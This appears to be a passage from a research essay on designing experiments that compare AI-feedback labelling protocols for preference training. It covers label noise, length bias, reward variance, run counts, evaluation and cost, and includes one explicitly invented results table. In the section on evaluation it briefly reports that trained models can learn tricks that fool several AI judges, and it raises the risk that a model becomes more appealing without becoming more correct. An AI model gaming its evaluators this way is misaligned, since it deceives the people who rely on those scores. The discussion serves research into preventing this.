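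In the same study, the reward model trained on the bare labels matched held-out human preferences more often than the one trained on the elaborate labels (77.9% against 74.2%), yet it produced the worse summariser. In another comparison, a much larger gap in agreement made little difference. Labels from the smallest PaLM 2 matched human preferences 62.7% of the time, compared with 78.0% for the largest. People preferred the resulting models to the starting model 68% and 71% of the time, respectively, a difference that could be due to chance. After the length correction, both figures were 59%.

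The small judge's errors may have been mostly random, in which case training could average them out. The reward model trained on its labels agreed with people 66.4% of the time, more often than the labels did, although the two were tested on different pairs.

### Which errors survive training?

Experiments with deliberately flipped labels show that DPO can tolerate some random error. *Unbiased Alignment for Large Language Models with Noisy Preferences* (2026) reports that, in one setting, the trained model beat its starting model 85.4% of the time with the original labels, 80.4% with a fifth of them flipped and 69.8% with two fifths flipped. In another, the figures were 72.2%, 64.6% and 56.1%. Flipping a fifth of the labels removes 40% of the signal, but the win rate's margin above 50% shrank by only 14% in the first setting and 34% in the second.

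Systematic errors can do far more damage than random ones at the same rate. Cho, Kim and Kim (2026), in *Learning Where It Matters*, trained a small model, Pythia-2.8B, with DPO after flipping labels either at random or to favour shorter answers. The table shows how often the trained model ranked test pairs correctly.

| Labels flipped | None | 10% | 20% | 30% | 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 63.3% | 62.3% | 62.9% | 58.5% | 57.0% |
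| By length | 63.3% | 51.7% | 54.3% | 54.3% | 52.0% |

Flipping 10% of the labels by length did more harm than flipping 40% at random. Dr. DPO, a variant of DPO designed to withstand noise, beat ordinary DPO at every rate of random flips but did worse once the rate of length-based flips reached 20%. A developer who mistakes a criterion shift for noise could therefore choose a remedy that makes the model worse.

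Training can go worse even when the error rate is lower. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) trained models on arithmetic with a checker that wrongly accepted answers slightly above or below the correct one. The models improved for a while, then stalled. They then made the checker accept near misses on only one side of the correct answer, which halved the range of wrong answers it let through. Training went worse, probably because the remaining errors all pushed the model in one direction. This was reinforcement learning, so the effect may be weaker in DPO.

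A judge's accuracy is still a rough guide to how well the trained model will do. In one study that Gupta and Joshi survey, judges that were at most 81% accurate left the model worse than before training, while judges that were at least 92% accurate improved it. In another, a much more accurate checker raised the trained model's score by only 0.8 points. Malik and colleagues conclude that accuracy on a benchmark is necessary but not sufficient for good results from reinforcement learning.

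One reason is that reinforcement learning uses the size of the difference between rewards, while accuracy counts only their order. Suppose one reward model gives two likely answers 0.501 and 0.500, and another gives them 0.9 and 0.2. Both rank the answers correctly, but the first gives the language model almost nothing to learn from. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, proved that the time needed for a given improvement is at least of the order of

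$$\frac{1}{V^{1/3}}$$

where $V$ is the average variance of the rewards across answers that the language model is likely to write. If the variance is a thousand times smaller, this minimum is ten times longer, even if the reward model ranks every pair correctly. Low variance might explain why Lee and colleagues' more accurate reward model trained the worse summariser, but they did not report the variance. In DPO, the size of the gaps matters mainly when the developer uses them to choose pairs.

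The choice of pairs can matter more than the protocol. Lin, Li and colleagues (2025) found in *Curriculum-RLAIF* that an AI judge's labels were less accurate on pairs where human annotators had been less confident. They then kept the number of pairs fixed but replaced three quarters of them with easier ones, in which they had prompted the model to write at least one answer well or badly, so only the hardest quarter needed a judge. They trained the reward model on the easiest pairs first. With Gemma-1-2B, the trained model's win rate over its starting model rose from 83% to 92% on harmlessness, from 86% to 93% on helpfulness and from 80% to 88% on summaries.

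### Fix the pairs, then let each protocol choose

A training experiment should therefore start with pairs that no protocol has selected. The group could take 30,000 pairs of answers, label the winner of each pair once with a simple protocol and once with an elaborate one, and train one model on each set of labels. To keep every pair in the data, it would break ties with the probability-weighted mean score. If the protocols give different labels for 15% of the pairs, the two training sets differ only in those 4,500 labels, so any lasting difference between the models comes from them.

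Next, each protocol would choose its own pairs from the same pool, with four answers to each request. The selection rule should use ranks, such as the middle third of all score gaps, because one protocol may spread its scores more widely than the other. Both protocols would then label both sets of pairs. The benchmark scores in this table are invented:

| | Simple labels | Elaborate labels |
|---|---|---|
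| Pairs chosen by the simple protocol | 43.0 | 42.6 |
| Pairs chosen by the elaborate protocol | 41.8 | 41.4 |

Here the elaborate labels cause a loss of 0.4 points, and the elaborate protocol's choice of pairs causes a loss of 1.2. An experiment in which each protocol labels only its own pairs, like that of He and colleagues, would show the total loss of 1.6 points but not how much came from the labels and how much from the choice of pairs.

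The experiment needs a starting model with room to improve. *A Critical Evaluation of AI Feedback for Aligning Large Language Models* (Sharma, Keh and colleagues) found that GPT-4's preference labels clearly helped most models first trained on GPT-3.5's answers, but barely helped models first trained on GPT-4's answers. If the experiment started with a model trained on GPT-4's answers, even a good and a bad protocol might look equivalent.

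Training one model on labels decided by coin flips would also be useful. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment in which random rewards raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on a mathematics benchmark by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 for correct rewards. Llama and OLMo models gained little from random rewards or got worse. The cause is disputed, but the result is a good reason to use at least two model families and benchmarks newer than the models.

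### Add random errors to the simple labels

Suppose the simple labels agree with people on 76% of pairs and the elaborate ones on 72%, and the elaborate labels train a worse model. To find out what kind of error made the model worse, the group can flip some of the simple labels at random until they also agree with people on 72% of pairs, then train another model on them.

If the group flips a share $f$ of the labels, some correct labels become wrong and some wrong ones become correct. Agreement falls from $A_s$ to $A_s - f(2A_s-1)$. To bring it down to the elaborate protocol's agreement, $A_e$, the share has to be

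$$f = \frac{A_s-A_e}{2A_s-1} = \frac{0.76-0.72}{0.52} \approx 7.7\%$$

or about 2,300 of the 30,000 labels. Random errors in the human votes don't bias this calculation, because they shrink the numerator and the denominator by the same factor. (If the elaborate labels agree with people more often, the group flips those instead.)

If the models trained on the flipped labels and the elaborate labels are about equally good, the elaborate protocol's errors behave like noise. If the elaborate labels produce a worse model, a criterion shift is the better explanation, because the two sets of labels are equally accurate.

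Flipping every label with the same probability could do more damage than natural noise, because it also reverses labels on pairs with an obvious winner. A judge's own random errors fall mostly on close pairs, where a wrong label may do little harm. A mild criterion shift might therefore go unnoticed. The group should add a version in which the chance of a flip depends on the judge's uncertainty, so that a label given with 55% confidence flips often and one given with 99% confidence almost never does. If the elaborate labels train a worse model than both versions, the evidence for a criterion shift is much stronger.

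The group also needs to know whether its experiment could detect a criterion shift. It can create one by flipping simple labels only when the flip favours the longer answer, until agreement again falls to 72%. If a model trained on these labels is no worse than the one trained on random flips, the experiment may be too insensitive, or a shift towards length may do little harm here.

### How many training runs?

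Two models trained on the same labels will differ by chance, so each set of labels needs several runs. If the standard deviation between runs is $\sigma$, the number of runs per arm needed for an 80% chance of detecting a difference $\delta$, with the usual 5% test, is about

$$n = \frac{2\,(1.96+0.84)^2\,\sigma^2}{\delta^2}$$

Assume that $\sigma$ is 0.5 points. A 0.3-point difference then takes

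$$n = \frac{2 \times 7.84 \times 0.25}{0.09} \approx 44$$

runs per arm. For a 2-point difference the formula gives 0.98, so one or two runs. But a single run can't show how much the results vary, and three per arm is a more sensible minimum.

The assumed standard deviation of 0.5 may be too low. Cho and colleagues trained Mistral-7B three times with each of two preference-training methods, SimPO and their own GAPO. On AlpacaEval 2, a chat benchmark, the standard deviation was 1.37 points for SimPO and 0.72 for GAPO. The table shows how many runs per arm the formula gives with each value.

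| Standard deviation between runs | 0.3-point difference | 1-point difference | 2-point difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 (assumed) | 44 | 4 | 1 |
| 0.72 | 91 | 9 | 3 |
| 1.37 | 327 | 30 | 8 |

A group could use a handful of runs to check the roughly 2-point advantage that He and colleagues found for scoring answers one at a time. Testing whether guidelines or explanations change the result by a few tenths of a point would take dozens or hundreds of runs.

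Using the same random seeds in every arm may considerably reduce the number of runs needed. In Cho and colleagues' experiment, the seed that gave SimPO its best result also gave GAPO its best. GAPO's lead was 3.45, 3.46 and 2.29 points on the three seeds, a standard deviation of 0.67. If the lead generally varies this little, about 40 matched pairs of runs could detect a 0.3-point difference between those methods, compared with about 209 runs of each method with unrelated seeds. Three seeds are too few to rely on, so the group should measure the effect of sharing seeds in a pilot.

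A new seed changes only the training run, so the judge should also relabel the pairs for each run, and the random flips should be redrawn each time. Otherwise, the result may depend on one particular set of labels. The group should also decide in advance when training stops. Lee and colleagues chose the final version of each model from four candidates, using an AI judge and their own reading of about a dozen examples, and this selection adds another source of variation.

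### Who should judge the trained models?

The main measure should be which answer people prefer when they see a new request and one answer from each of two arms, in random order, without knowing which labels trained which model. The group needs about 780 comparisons for an 80% chance of detecting a 55% preference, and about 4,900 for a 52% preference. It should spread these over all the training runs, because thousands of votes on a single pair of models show only which of those two is better.

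An AI judge can cover more requests, but it should be a different model from the labeller. Sharma and colleagues deliberately used the same model and prompt to label the training data and evaluate the results, to give AI feedback the best chance. In a comparison of protocols, that choice would favour whichever protocol most resembled the evaluation. Lin and colleagues made a safer choice, labelling with Llama-3.3-70B and evaluating with GPT-4o. The group could also run the evaluation with both a bare and an elaborate prompt, to see whether each favours the model trained on labels from a similar prompt. Changing the judge isn't a complete safeguard, because Liu and colleagues found in their study of reasoning judges that models can learn tricks that work on more than one AI judge.

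Testing a model on math problems, programming tasks with tests, and requests with a required format would show whether it had become more correct or only more appealing. The group should report these results separately, because a criterion shift might improve one and worsen another, which an overall average would hide.

Length needs its own analysis. Lee and colleagues corrected for it by fitting a model that predicts, from the ratio of two summaries' lengths, which one people prefer, then using its prediction for summaries of equal length. This correction can remove real improvements, such as when better labels teach a model to include an important fact and its summary gets longer as a result. The group should report results with and without the correction, and also compare answers written under a word limit. Counts of lists, headings and confident phrases would show whether a protocol had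 taught the model a style.

### Spend the same amount on each protocol

All the comparisons so far give each protocol the same number of labels, but developers have limited budgets. If a label from a bare prompt costs half as much as one from an elaborate protocol, the fair comparison is between 30,000 labels from the elaborate protocol and 60,000 from the bare prompt, with the latter covering a larger set of pairs.

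Lee and colleagues estimated that each AI label cost $0.06 with the detailed prompt and an explanation, which accounted for less than a cent of that. The instructions ran to more than 300 words, so a bare prompt would have cost roughly half as much. If all the errors are random, raising agreement from 76.1% to 78.0% helps about as much as adding 15% more labels, but the bare prompt would provide about twice as many labels for the same money. Lee and colleagues didn't train a model on twice as many bare labels, so the 59% preference for the elaborate protocol doesn't show that it was the better use of the money.

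Long explanations change the costs much more. Liu and colleagues trained three versions of an 8-billion-parameter judge to imitate a larger one, with different amounts of reasoning before the score:

| Reasoning effort | Average length in tokens | Agreement with the larger judge |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 43 | 79.9 |
| Medium | 200 | 86.0 |
| High | 982 | 89.3 |

Going from low to medium effort added 6.1 points and used about 160 more tokens, while going from medium to high added 3.3 points and used about 780 more.

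The number of answers in the prompt also affects how much compute is needed. Scoring four answers one at a time takes four calls, while comparing every pair in both orders takes 12. With eight answers, the two methods take eight and 56 calls. In Liu and colleagues' reinforcement learning experiments, training with a pairwise judge took roughly six times as long as training with one that scored single answers.

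The budget should include the cost of writing the extra answers and training on them, which may exceed the cost of the labels. Extra labels are cheap if the developer already has far more pairs than it can label, but if every new pair needs two long answers from an expensive model, a more accurate protocol may be a better use of the money.

To see how the balance changes, the group could train models on 7,500, 15,000, 30,000 and 60,000 labels from each protocol and plot their scores against the total cost. These runs would also test the cause in another way, since more labels should close a gap caused by noise but not one caused by a criterion shift.
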